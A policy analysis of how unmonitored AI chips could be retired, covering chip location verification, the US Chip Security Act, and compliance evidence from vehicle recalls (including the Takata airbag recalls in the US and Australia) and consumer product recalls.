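# Retiring unmonitored AI chips: what recalls, buybacks and amnesties suggest about compliance

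## AI chips that cannot be monitored, and what it would mean to retire them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), and people in the industry still use "GPU" for the data-centre chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Computing capacity is now commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip on sale since 2022. Older chips count as a fraction of an H100, and newer ones as several.

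Most of the installed base, meaning all AI chips already sold and still working, is unmonitored: no outside party can reliably verify where these chips are and what they compute. A retirement programme would take unmonitored chips out of use through surrender, trade-in, destruction or permanent disabling. No government has such a programme. Whether one could work depends largely on whether owners would comply, and the evidence on that comes from other goods: recalled cars and appliances, guns, gold, banknotes and telecoms equipment.

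Most present work on monitoring grew out of export control. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of chips anyway. To enforce export controls, a regulator mainly needs to know which country a chip is in. Under a treaty to limit AI development, such as the draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published, inspectors would also need to know how chips were being used, because owners in a permitted country could still use them for forbidden work.

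Chips are hard to follow partly because of how they reach their users. A designer often sells to a server manufacturer, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, and any of these sales can be the one where the chip goes astray. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the US export regulator has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. (The regulator is the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, part of the Department of Commerce.)

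A data-centre GPU does not report on itself unless its owner installs software for that purpose. Nvidia now offers such software, called Fleet Intelligence, which runs on the host computer and streams data about the chips to an Nvidia service. According to Nvidia, the service supports Hopper (the H100's generation), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only on the last two. Attestation uses cryptography to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. An H100's owner can therefore enrol it, but the service does not give an outsider this proof. Nvidia does not list the A100, which is from the generation before Hopper, as supported.

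### Location verification and on-chip mechanisms

Location verification is any method of checking where a chip physically is. In the method that has drawn the most interest, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after t seconds must come from within a distance of ct/2, where c is the speed of light. If a chip in Shenzhen poses as a chip in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip to a Singapore server takes at least about 17 milliseconds, and longer over real cables, whereas a chip across town would answer in one or two. Because the owner can only delay a reply, he can make a chip look farther from the server than it is, but not nearer.

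That asymmetry is why *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), rates the method as harder to falsify than GPS, though much less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate of about 20 miles at best, which is too rough to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The timing also doesn't show who is using the chip, which matters when customers rent it from another continent. The physics protects only the signal, not the secret key, so someone who extracted the key and put it in a machine in Singapore would pass the test.

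The 20-mile figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, judging whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspection and the timed signal passed. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timed signal did. The team still wants inspectors to follow up leads. A retirement programme would also need them because a timed signal cannot show whether a chip that has stopped responding is destroyed, broken or merely unplugged.

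Location checks are one kind of on-chip mechanism, meaning hardware, firmware or software on the chip that lets an outside party check on it or restrict it. Attestation is one of the milder kinds, and an operating licence is one of the stricter ones. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans a bill under which an advanced GPU would need a licence, verified before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the licence had to be renewed periodically, a government could retire the chip by declining to renew it, and the owner's cooperation would matter much less. Chips already in the field have no such lock, so retiring them depends on their owners' compliance.

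Published estimates of how long the simple methods would take to implement cluster around a year. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar sets out methods chosen because governments and firms could implement them in approximately one year. IAPS finds a pure-software version of the timed signal feasible and relatively cheap "in the near future", but gives no date. The industry is more pessimistic in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's own representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

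Nvidia's later conduct fits Foster's version better than the association's. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies whose business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the tool as inferring location from server data and signal delay, so some form of the timed signal is already in use.

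The closest thing to a timetable for stronger mechanisms that need new hardware is the legal one in the bill described below, which runs to about four years. Software can be added to some chips after sale if the owner agrees to install it, but new hardware cannot. Until chips with the new hardware ship, each quarter's sales add to the stock that a retirement programme would eventually have to track down.

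### The Chip Security Act

The most advanced attempt to make monitoring compulsory is the US Chip Security Act. Its House sponsors introduced it on May 15, 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. It applied to chips in two US export-control classes, 3A090 (advanced AI chips) and 4A090 (computers that contain them), according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

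The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the aim as security mechanisms "for advanced chips we export abroad". By July, lawmakers were moving to fold three export-control measures aimed at China into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and Beijing was objecting, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed,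 and expected the text of the package within days. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so enactment looks likely. As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law, and the final wording may differ from the committee's.

Rehman (2026), who notes having no legal training, quotes the operative parts of the March text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require a security mechanism on any covered chip "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". The 2025 version allowed 180 days for this. Commerce then has two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more in which it may choose to require them, which gives the figure of about four years. Legislators set that ceiling, so it shows how much delay they will tolerate,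 which may be much longer than the engineering takes.

The mechanism need not be on the chip. The definition includes periodic on-site audits, and Commerce chooses among the options. Rehman objects that an owner who knows roughly when the auditors are coming can move incriminating hardware beforehand. This seems right, and it would apply equally to audits of a chip surrender.

For retirement, the trouble is the Act's trigger. The duty attaches when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad. Read literally, the March wording leaves out large parts of the installed base:

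- Chips that went straight into American data centres and stay there. Nobody ever exported them.
- Chips already abroad whose owners keep them where they are. Resale within the country would count as a transfer and could bring them in, but an owner who sits tight stays out.
- Chips already in smugglers' hands. A further sale might fall under the Act on paper, though the seller is the last person who would fit a tracker.
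- Chips below the performance thresholds, and chips that Chinese firms design and make at home without ever coming under US export law.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described its aim by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The bill covers only future movements of chips, and it deals only with where they are. Even if a chip fully complied with the Act, its use would still be unmonitored.

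### Recall, buyback, amnesty, surrender order

Governments and manufacturers have tried to get things back from the public in several ways, and the names are easy to muddle.

| Programme | Why the holder should act | What the holder receives | What happens if the holder ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The maker or a regulator has found a fault | Repair, replacement or refund | Usually nothing, except that the fault remains |
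| Buyback | A government or other body offers payment | Money | Nothing if surrender is voluntary; a penalty if it is compulsory |
| Amnesty | The item is illegal to hold, and prosecution is suspended for a time | Immunity, sometimes a chance to register the item | The holder goes back to risking prosecution |
| Surrender order | The state commands delivery of a privately held asset | Usually a fixed price | A penalty |

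Real programmes mix these approaches. A government that bans a type of gun may pay owners to hand it in and suspend prosecutions during the same months, making the programme both a compulsory buyback and an amnesty.

The distinctions matter because each type relies on a different motive. A driver with a defective airbag benefits from complying with a recall, so the obstacle is usually that he never opened the letter or hasn't found time for the repair. A voluntary buyback works only if it offers at least the owner's reservation value, the lowest payment at which he would willingly give the item up. Amnesties draw people who were already uneasy about what they had. A surrender order relies on the fear of a penalty, which depends on whether the state could ever find out.

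AI chips work and earn money, so calling a chip programme a "recall", as if the chips were faulty, would suggest the wrong motive and probably the wrong expectations about coverage. No precedent exists, but the definitions suggest that lawful owners would face something like a compulsory buyback or a surrender order, and holders of smuggled chips something like an amnesty.

### Coverage, and what it leaves behind

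Coverage is the share of targeted items still in existence that a programme recovers, disables or fixes. If N is the number of such items when the programme starts and R is the number it deals with, coverage is

C = R / N

and the residual stock, the items still in use and outside the programme when it ends, is

N(1 − C) = N − R

(This ignores items that wear out while the programme runs.) N is the denominator, and most of the difficulty lies there.

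If a programme recovers 60,000 items, its coverage is 100% if 60,000 existed, but 25% if 240,000 existed, with 180,000 still unrecovered. The press release could be identical in both cases. Without an independent estimate of how many existed, the 60,000 measures only how much the programme collected.

In the second formula, officials usually know R quite well because they counted it, but any error in N passes in full into the estimate of the residual stock. If they underestimate N by 50,000, their estimate of what remains will be 50,000 too low. The error is also unlikely to be random, because people who mean to keep an item have good reason to keep it out of the records used to estimate N.

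The phrase "still in existence" also matters. Suppose a maker sold 100,000 heaters that could catch fire, owners have since scrapped 30,000, and the maker has repaired 56,000 of the rest. That is 56% of the heaters sold, but 80% of those still in existence. Agencies can also raise the reported rate through deemed compliance, which means counting an item as dealt with although nobody recovered it, for example because its owner could not be found. If an agency counts 10,000 untraceable heaters this way, the reported rate rises to 94%, although 14,000 faulty heaters are still in people's houses.

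AI chips differ so much in power that the share of chips collected can be a poor measure of the computing capacity retired. If a stock consisted of 900 old chips worth 0.3 H100-equivalents each and 100 new ones worth 3 each, a programme that collected every old chip and no new one would cover 90% of the chips but 47% of the computing capacity. An owner choosing what to hand in would presumably start with the old ones.

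Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but did not say how many are installed in total, and Voltgrid News rightly did not treat the figure as a share. A register would help fill that gap. IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry, and the March text of the Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to keep one for advanced chips sold abroad, listing where each chip is and who uses it. Rehman points out that this record is optional and argues that it should be mandatory, partly because inspectors under a later treaty could use it. This may be the bill's most useful clause for a retirement programme because it would supply part of N, though only for exported chips.

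No legislature has enacted a chip retirement programme, so no coverage rate exists for one. A forecast has to rely on reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar enough to give a starting estimate. None of those available is a close match. Car owners want their airbags to work, and a gold coin earns its holder nothing, whereas a working AI chip brings in rent every hour it runs. The cases also vary a good deal in how well anyone knew the total number of items covered. Vehicles are the natural place to begin because states register them.

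## Vehicle recalls, including the Takata airbags in two countries

A carmaker starting a recall knows from state registers roughly how many affected vehicles exist and who last owned them. Few other efforts to reach goods already sold start with such good records. Even so, about two in five recalled vehicles from the major makers in the United States still have the fault more than a year after a free repair becomes available.

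### How a US recall runs

A recall begins when the manufacturer or the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a federal standard. The manufacturer files a report with NHTSA and then has 60 days to write to owners by first-class mail. It gets most of the addresses from firms that compile state registration records. If no repair is available yet, it sends an interim letter and writes again when one is. Dealers do the repair free of charge, and the manufacturer reports progress quarterly for two years and then annually for three more.

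Owners can ignore all this. Federal law does not require them to get a recalled vehicle repaired, according to GAO's *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.)

The formula for completion, in NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), is

completion rate = vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

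"Remedied" includes vehicles that a dealer inspected and found sound. NHTSA excludes cars that no longer exist, so it comes close to measuring coverage in the sense used here. The weakness is the "otherwise unavailable" category, which appears to include cars whose owners manufacturers reported they could not reach, for instance because the letter was returned. If the owner has moved, the car is usually still on the road.

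If dealers have repaired 60,000 of 90,000 surviving cars, for example, the completion rate is 67%, but it rises to 75% if the maker deducts 10,000 cars whose owners it couldn't find. NHTSA acknowledges it cannot independently verify the repairs or the deductions. In NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), one stakeholder estimated the share of vehicles wrongly labelled unreachable to be as high as 50%.

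### What NHTSA found in 3,297 recalls

For the 2025 study, NHTSA examined 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks from 2010 to 2022. They covered about 336 million vehicles, though the same car can appear in several recalls. NHTSA compared the recalls at the fifth quarterly report after a repair became available and weighted each by its number of vehicles.

By that point the major manufacturers had fixed 61% of the vehicles they recalled. The worst year was 2015, at 52%, and the best was 2022, at 69%. NHTSA's 2026 report gives a slightly higher average, 65.8%, for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. It covers different years and a wider set of recalls, so the difference isn't evidence that owners have become more diligent. Among manufacturers, Subaru averaged more than 80% over 2018–2022 and BMW 49%, though NHTSA cautions that some makers had harder recalls.

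Recalls have much lower completion rates when the repair is delayed. Dealers fixed roughly 80% of the vehicles when the manufacturer offered a repair within 60 days of its report to NHTSA, but roughly 50% when the repair took a year to arrive. Both groups had the same amount of time, because NHTSA starts counting the five quarters only when the repair is available. NHTSA suggests that some owners get frustrated or lose interest after asking for a repair that nobody can do yet. Delay probably doesn't explain the whole 30-point difference, because the recalls with the longest delays include those for Takata airbags, which were also very large and covered many old cars.

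To separate such influences, NHTSA built a statistical model. It started with thirteen candidate factors, among them the component at fault, the size of the recall, and whether the description of the risk contained words such as "fire" or "death". A first pass with random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and ranks the inputs by how much they help, left three:

- the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall
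- the manufacturer
- the time between the report to NHTSA and the availability of a repair

NHTSA then compared eight types of model on those three factors and chose gradient boosted regression, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

The model predicted completion rates to within 10 percentage points for 61% of recalls, and for 65% of those by major manufacturers. (This 61% is unrelated to the 61% of vehicles fixed.) If the model predicts 60%, there is a fair chance the true figure is below 50% or above 70%. NHTSA measured this accuracy on the recalls it had used to build the model, so the model would probably be less accurate on new ones.

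The three factors also do not fully explain why people comply. Drawing on published research and interviews with 27 organisations, GAO listed convenience, the owner's perception of the danger, awareness of the recall, availability of parts, and vehicle age as factors in compliance. NHTSA has no direct data on convenience or perceived danger. It admits that its search for frightening words is a poor measure of perceived danger, because "crash" can appear in a recall over a misprinted tyre-pressure label.

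NHTSA had thousands of cases, all involving the same kind of product under the same law, and its estimates were still off by more than 10 points about two times in five. Any estimate of AI chip coverage inferred from a handful of cases involving guns, coins and phones should have a much wider margin of error.

### Older vehicles, and a table that appears to be wrong

A table in NHTSA's 2025 study gives completion rates by the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall. The printed rates are far lower for middle-aged vehicles than for old ones, although NHTSA writes in its commentary that rates fall with age. In NHTSA's earlier *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021, though NHTSA elsewhere dates it to 2022), rates do fall with age.

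| Age of oldest vehicle | 2025 study as printed (2018–2022 recalls) | 2021 report (2014–2018 recalls) | 2025 study with the last two rows swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 84.1% | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 34.2% | 61.7% | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 62.6% | 44.8% | 34.2% |

Both studies cover 2018 recalls. The 2021 report gives completion rates of 66.2% for vehicles aged 4–9 and 40.5% for those aged 10 and over. The 2025 study gives 40.4% and 65.7% for the same age groups, nearly the same figures in reverse order. GAO gives no rates by age band, but it also found that older vehicles are less likely to be repaired.

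The 2025 study's appendix settles the matter by arithmetic. It breaks completion down by the model year of the oldest vehicle. For recalls issued in 2022, no model year from 2012 or earlier got above 62.5%, yet the printed average for vehicles aged ten or more is 66.2%. An average cannot be higher than every number that goes into it. The recalls of 2021 have the same problem. The rows are almost certainly transposed, and the right figures are 84.1%, 62.6% and 34.2%. (The decimals deserve little trust in any case. For 2018 recalls of the newest vehicles, NHTSA's figure moved from 79.1% in one study to 88.9% in the other.)

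The true effect of age may be even larger. Manufacturers don't tell NHTSA how many vehicles of each model year they have fixed, so a recall with one ten-year-old model and several newer ones goes into the oldest age band. Two Toyota recalls in 2013 allow a cleaner comparison. Dealers repaired 88% of the new Camrys in one and 37% of the 2003 Camrys in the other.

Owners of old cars are harder to find and have less contact with the manufacturer, though the cars themselves are no harder to fix. A new car goes back to a franchised dealer for warranty work, and the dealer has the buyer's telephone number. Ten years later, the car may have had three owners, and an independent garage services it. Age is therefore largely a proxy for lost contact between maker and owner. If that is right, the fact that most AI chips are new is less reassuring than it seems, because the maker can lose track of a chip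 that passes through two resellers before anyone has even switched it on.

### Takata in the United States

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators whose ammonium nitrate propellant can degrade over years of heat and humidity. A degraded inflator may explode when the airbag deploys and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. The US recalls grew to cover 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. According to GAO's 2024 report, the inflators had caused 27 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the United States.

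At first, dealers had very few replacement parts to install. By November 2014, they had repaired 6% of the recalled cars, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). Nissan said buying inflators from other suppliers was "not feasible" because the parts would need re-engineering and validation. In October 2016, NHTSA (2016) counted 11.4 million replaced airbags.

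NHTSA took over scheduling the Takata repairs through a coordinated programme that it ordered in November 2015. It sorted vehicles into priority groups by age and exposure to heat and humidity, directed scarce parts to the most dangerous ones, and set deadlines for the manufacturers. An independent monitor, the lawyer John Buretta, oversaw the work until the end of 2020.

Repairs were steady but slow. The manufacturers had until the end of 2017 to fix 19.5 million of the riskiest airbags, but Automotive Fleet reported that about 6.2 million were still unaccounted for in June 2018. By NHTSA's count, which Axios (2020) reported in January 2020, 36 million of the roughly 56 million recalled airbags had been repaired and 15.9 million had not. The remaining 4 million or so were presumably in cars that owners had scrapped or exported. The repair rate was 64% if those airbags are counted and 69%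 if they are not.

Buretta's reports are the best evidence on what held the recalls back. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020) showed that campaigns relying on ordinary mailings typically stalled at around 60% completion. Registration records were wrong for about half the remaining vehicles. In an earlier report with the same title (Buretta, 2018), canvassers who knocked on doors in Houston and South Florida found that nearly half the records didn't identify the right owner. The listed owner had sold the car in four-fifths of those cases and had moved in the rest.

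When canvassers did reach an owner, few refused. In the first Houston trial, 85% of the owners they spoke to booked a repair, though some may not have followed through. Across the canvassing trials, where a technician could come to the owner's home, three-quarters of the repairs were done that way. Letters carrying the logo of the state motor vehicle department roughly tripled the repair rate in several states, but from a low base. In Arkansas, the tripled rate was still fewer than 30 repairs per 1,000 outstanding inflators in each reporting period.

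By December 2020 the manufacturers had reached 79% completion across the first ten of twelve priority groups. According to Buretta, completion at 18 months was 120% to 200% higher than in other recalls of similarly old vehicles. He had helped to run the programme, and few other defects have caused such widely publicised deaths. But the margin is large, and differences between manufacturers also suggest that the programme's methods helped. Those that combined several sources of owner data and updated them often were 23 percentage points ahead of the others in the highest-risk groups. One had reached 90% completion in several later priority groups by the end of 2018, although no law required its customers to have their airbags replaced.

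The latest overall US figure appears to be GAO's "almost 80 percent", from January 2024. GAO credits it to the methods Buretta had described, so it may be his 2020 figure rounded up.

The recalls are continuing. In February 2026 the American arm of Fiat Chrysler told the owners of about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles to stop driving them, according to CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026). In November Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million more vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). About 1.12 million of them are in the United States, according to Potter's *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*. Honda will start sending interim letters on December 18, and the replacements will continue into 2027, so some owners will again learn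 of the danger before it can be fixed.

### Australia's compulsory recall

Australian carmakers had been recalling Takata airbags voluntarily since 2009. In February 2018 the government made the recall compulsory, with a deadline of December 31, 2020. The Australian Government's *Consumer Goods (Motor Vehicles With Affected Takata Airbag Inflators ...) Recall Notice* (2018) made suppliers responsible for the recall, meaning whoever first sold the vehicle in Australia. Suppliers had to follow a quarterly completion schedule and have the consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), approve their plans for contacting owners.

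The notice also required suppliers to make repairs less inconvenient for owners. If a repair would take longer than 24 hours, the supplier had to provide a loan car or other transport on request. Owners of cars with the most dangerous inflators could have the car towed or have a technician come to them. An owner who lived more than 250 kilometres from the nearest workshop, or on an island without one, could ask for special arrangements at the supplier's expense.

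The notice did not require owners to bring their vehicles in for repair. The states and territories pressured them to do so by applying registration sanctions to unrepaired vehicles, and an owner who kept ignoring the letters could lose the right to drive the car.

The Australian Treasury announced that 99.9% of 3.06 million affected vehicles "have been recalled", and the ACCC used the same percentage. NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress later attributed Australia's "99.9 percent completion rate" to a registration ban.

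### How many Australian cars got a new airbag

The 99.9% includes deemed compliance. Under the recall notice, a supplier could satisfy its duty without replacing the inflator if it showed the ACCC that one of these applied:

- The owner had not brought the car in despite repeated notices.
- The supplier had followed its approved plan and still could not contact the owner.
- Nobody had registered the car for at least two consecutive years.
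- The car had been scrapped, exported or stolen.

This is a reasonable way to decide when a manufacturer has done enough, and the notice still required replacement of any inflator that later turned up at a dealer. But it overstates how many dangerous airbags are gone, because a supplier got the same credit for a car whose owner had ignored five letters as for a car that had been crushed.

Product Safety Australia (2021), the ACCC's recall website, reports that by the end of February 2021 suppliers had repaired 2,746,043 vehicles, the ACCC or the suppliers had deemed another 311,886 compliant, and 1,834 remained outstanding. Of the vehicles deemed compliant, 118,020 had been written off or stolen, 94,927 were unregistered, 58,198 had owners who did not respond, and 40,741 had owners who could not be contacted. The rate can be recalculated from these figures using several denominators.

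| Denominator | Vehicles | Share physically repaired |
|---|---|---|
| All recalled vehicles | 3,059,763 | 89.7% |
| Excluding written-off and stolen vehicles | 2,941,743 | 93.3% |
| Also excluding vehicles unregistered for two years | 2,846,816 | 96.5% |
| Also excluding vehicles whose owners nobody could contact | 2,806,075 | 97.9% |

Coverage is probably between 93.3% and 96.5%, depending on how many of the unregistered cars still exist. It could be a little higher if the ACCC is right that many of the unresponsive owners' cars have also left the road. That is an excellent result, but about 100,000 vehicles could remain even if every unregistered car has been scrapped, compared with an official figure of fewer than 2,000.

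Writing a car off doesn't always dispose of its airbag, either. The recall notice has separate rules for salvaged inflators, which require anyone who deals in airbags to look for affected ones and report them. AI chips would have the same weakness, since a server written off as scrap may still contain working chips.

At the end of 2019, with a year to go, the ACCC counted 256,000 vehicles outstanding. If the total number of recalled vehicles stayed the same, suppliers repaired about 152,000 of these over the next fourteen months and deeming removed about 102,000, so roughly 40% of these completions involved no new airbag.

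Product Safety Australia lists eleven manufacturers as 100.00% "rectified", but that column must include deemed vehicles as well as repaired ones. Its figures for all manufacturers add up to about 3.06 million vehicles, while actual repairs came to 2.75 million.

The recall depended heavily on the registers. Suppliers replaced between 91% and 96% of the affected airbags in every state and territory, but only 40% of the roughly 171,000 airbags in vehicles that the manufacturers could not place in any state. Most of the rest of that group were eventually deemed compliant. No doubt some of those vehicles no longer existed, which is partly why nobody could place them.

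### What besides compulsion could explain the gap

On roughly the same definition, then, Australia reached perhaps 93% to 96% and the United States about 79%. The comparison is rough. In the notes to its latest annual list of completion rates, NHTSA warns against comparing even American recalls with one another, because parts shortages affect some more than others. It is also unclear how many unreachable vehicles the American figure leaves out. NHTSA reported in 2026 that as many as 30% of Takata vehicles were unreachable. Still, differences in definition alone can't explain a gap of 14 points or more.

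The Takata recall was compulsory for manufacturers in both countries, since NHTSA, the US regulator, also ordered them to replace the airbags by fixed dates. The legal difference was that Australia put pressure on owners too, through vehicle registration. Comparing the two countries is therefore at best a test of sanctions on owners, and several other things differed at the same time.

Parts supply is the most obvious explanation. The United States recalled millions of cars when almost no replacement parts existed, and many owners heard about the problem long before a dealer could fix it. Most Australian repairs came later. Suppliers there had fixed only about 220,000 vehicles by the end of 2016, and the compulsory phase began more than three years after the American shortage of 2014. If NHTSA's finding on delay carries over to Australia, the difference in timing could explain much of the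 gap. The number of inflators needed would have made the American shortage worse, since the United States needed 67 million and Australia about 4 million.

Fear may also have prompted repairs. A Takata airbag killed a driver or passenger in Sydney in July 2017. Australian repairs rose from 44,533 that month to 128,759 in August and peaked at 133,689 in September, more than five months before the compulsory recall took effect. By the end of February 2018, suppliers had done 38% of the repairs they would eventually do. Publicity may have sent owners to dealers, new parts may have arrived, or manufacturers may have hurried because they expected a compulsory recall. It isn't possible to tell these explanations apart from the monthly figures.

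The repair figures suggest that the recall order later pushed manufacturers to act. Repairs had fallen to about 40,000 a month by February 2018, but rose to 124,394 in August, just after the law began requiring suppliers to start recalling vehicles on July 1. Ten manufacturers, with some 720,000 vehicles in total, began only after that date.

Australia also made repairs more convenient by requiring every supplier to offer loan cars and special arrangements. American manufacturers mostly left such help to local dealers, and at the end of 2017 only six manufacturers offered even limited repairs at the owner's home. American completion rates rose to Australian levels when the car was easy to find and the repair took almost no effort. NHTSA describes a manufacturer that worked with a vehicle auction house, where the cars were in one place and no private owner had to give up time, and got about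 90% of the vehicles with open recalls repaired. NHTSA officials also told GAO that recalls fixed by sending software to the car have very high completion rates because the owner has hardly anything to do.

Nobody has isolated the effect of the registration sanctions. Germany and Japan have also used them, but NHTSA gives no completion rates for either country. The United States may yet provide a test. On December 1, 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata victims, urged officials in 56 US states and territories to require recall repairs when owners renew a registration, have a car inspected or sell it, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026). NHTSA is concerned that such a rule would fall hardest on poorer households, which own more of the old cars.

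If such sanctions work, it is because drivers have to report to the authorities regularly and cannot easily use an unregistered car in public. The owner of an AI chip does not have to report to the authorities and can run the chip indefinitely inside a private building.

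## Consumer product recalls and the Samsung Galaxy Note7

Most household goods have no equivalent of a vehicle register, so a firm that recalls a heater or a toy often has no idea who owns it. In the United States the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees these recalls. Nearly all are voluntary: the firm agrees with CPSC on how to notify people and what to offer them. CPSC's main measure of success is

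correction rate = units repaired, replaced or refunded / units recalled × 100

### Unsold stock and the 65% figure

In July 2017 CPSC staff presented an analysis of 865 closed product-defect cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) reports a correction rate of 65%, close to the rate for American vehicle recalls. But the 65% includes units still held by manufacturers, distributors and retailers. Those units are easy to deal with, because a retail chain knows what is on its shelves and can clear them with one instruction.

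Consumers responded much less. The staff presentation put their correction rate at 6% when the firm announced the recall by press release, and at 50% when it could contact at least 95% of buyers directly. Williams's written summary omits both figures but calls direct notice the most effective kind. If firms corrected every unsold unit and 6% of the sold ones, an overall rate of 65% would mean that about 63% of the recalled units had never reached a consumer. This is only an illustration, because the real cases mixed both kinds of notice, but it shows how a respectable overall rate can come mostly from unsold units.

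Kids In Danger's *Recall Reality* (2024) shows the same pattern in children's products recalled in 2022. The group, an American non-profit, requested progress reports on 96 recalls and received 34 usable ones. On average, firms had dealt with 46% of all units (43% elsewhere in the report) but only 22% of those in consumers' hands. Individual recalls ranged from 0% to 100%. Another 23 reports were redacted under a law that gives manufacturers a say in what CPSC releases. The redacted recalls were on average 4.7 times as large as the usable ones, and one of them covered 2.2 million baby rockers, so the 22% is weak evidence about the biggest recalls.

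A chip retirement programme could inflate its results in the same way by counting chips that a distributor had not yet sold.

### Direct notice and public notice

A recall notice works only if the owner sees it, understands it, decides to act and follows through. CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012), a staff report to Congress, divides this process into twelve steps and notes that fewer people remain at each one. Letters and phone calls get more people past the first step, but firms often don't know whom to contact. The staff studied 32 recalls of cribs and strollers, covering more than 13 million units. The firms tried to contact about 467,000 customers directly, or fewer than 4 for every 100 units sold.

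The gap between press releases (6%) and direct notice (50%) is not due to direct notice alone, because nobody randomly assigned firms to either method. A firm that can reach 95% of its buyers probably sold the product recently, and often online or through its own shops. It may also have sold something expensive, which people return more readily. The 2012 report cites British research in which products under £10 usually had recall rates below 10%, while more expensive ones reached 44–51%. That difference is nearly as large as the one between press releases and direct notice, so price could account for a good part of the apparent effect of direct notice.

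Child car seats offer a somewhat better test. From 1993, American manufacturers had to include a postage-paid registration card with each new seat. By NHTSA's estimate, which CPSC staff cite, registration rose from 3% to an average of 27%, and the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%. If the cards caused the whole improvement, each extra 100 registered seats produced about 32 extra repairs (7.7 points divided by 24). That suggests a large effect, though smaller than the 44-point gap in CPSC's cases. This estimate is rough because other things changed during the 1990s and registered owners may have moved before a recall.

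There is less evidence on how the hazard level affects owners' responses. The staff report says that owners who think the risk is small may keep using the product. But Williams lists the 2017 presentation's breakdowns as price, product category, type of remedy, type of recall and position in the supply chain, not hazard level. Several people at the workshop suggested that CPSC separate serious hazards from minor ones more clearly, to see whether owners would respond better.

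### Products that owners throw away

The correction rate doesn't count people who respond to a recall by throwing the product away. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) gives the example of a toy from a fast-food meal, which few parents would return for a replacement. If half the owners threw such a toy away and 5% asked for a replacement, the correction rate would be 5%, although 55% of the toys would be out of use.

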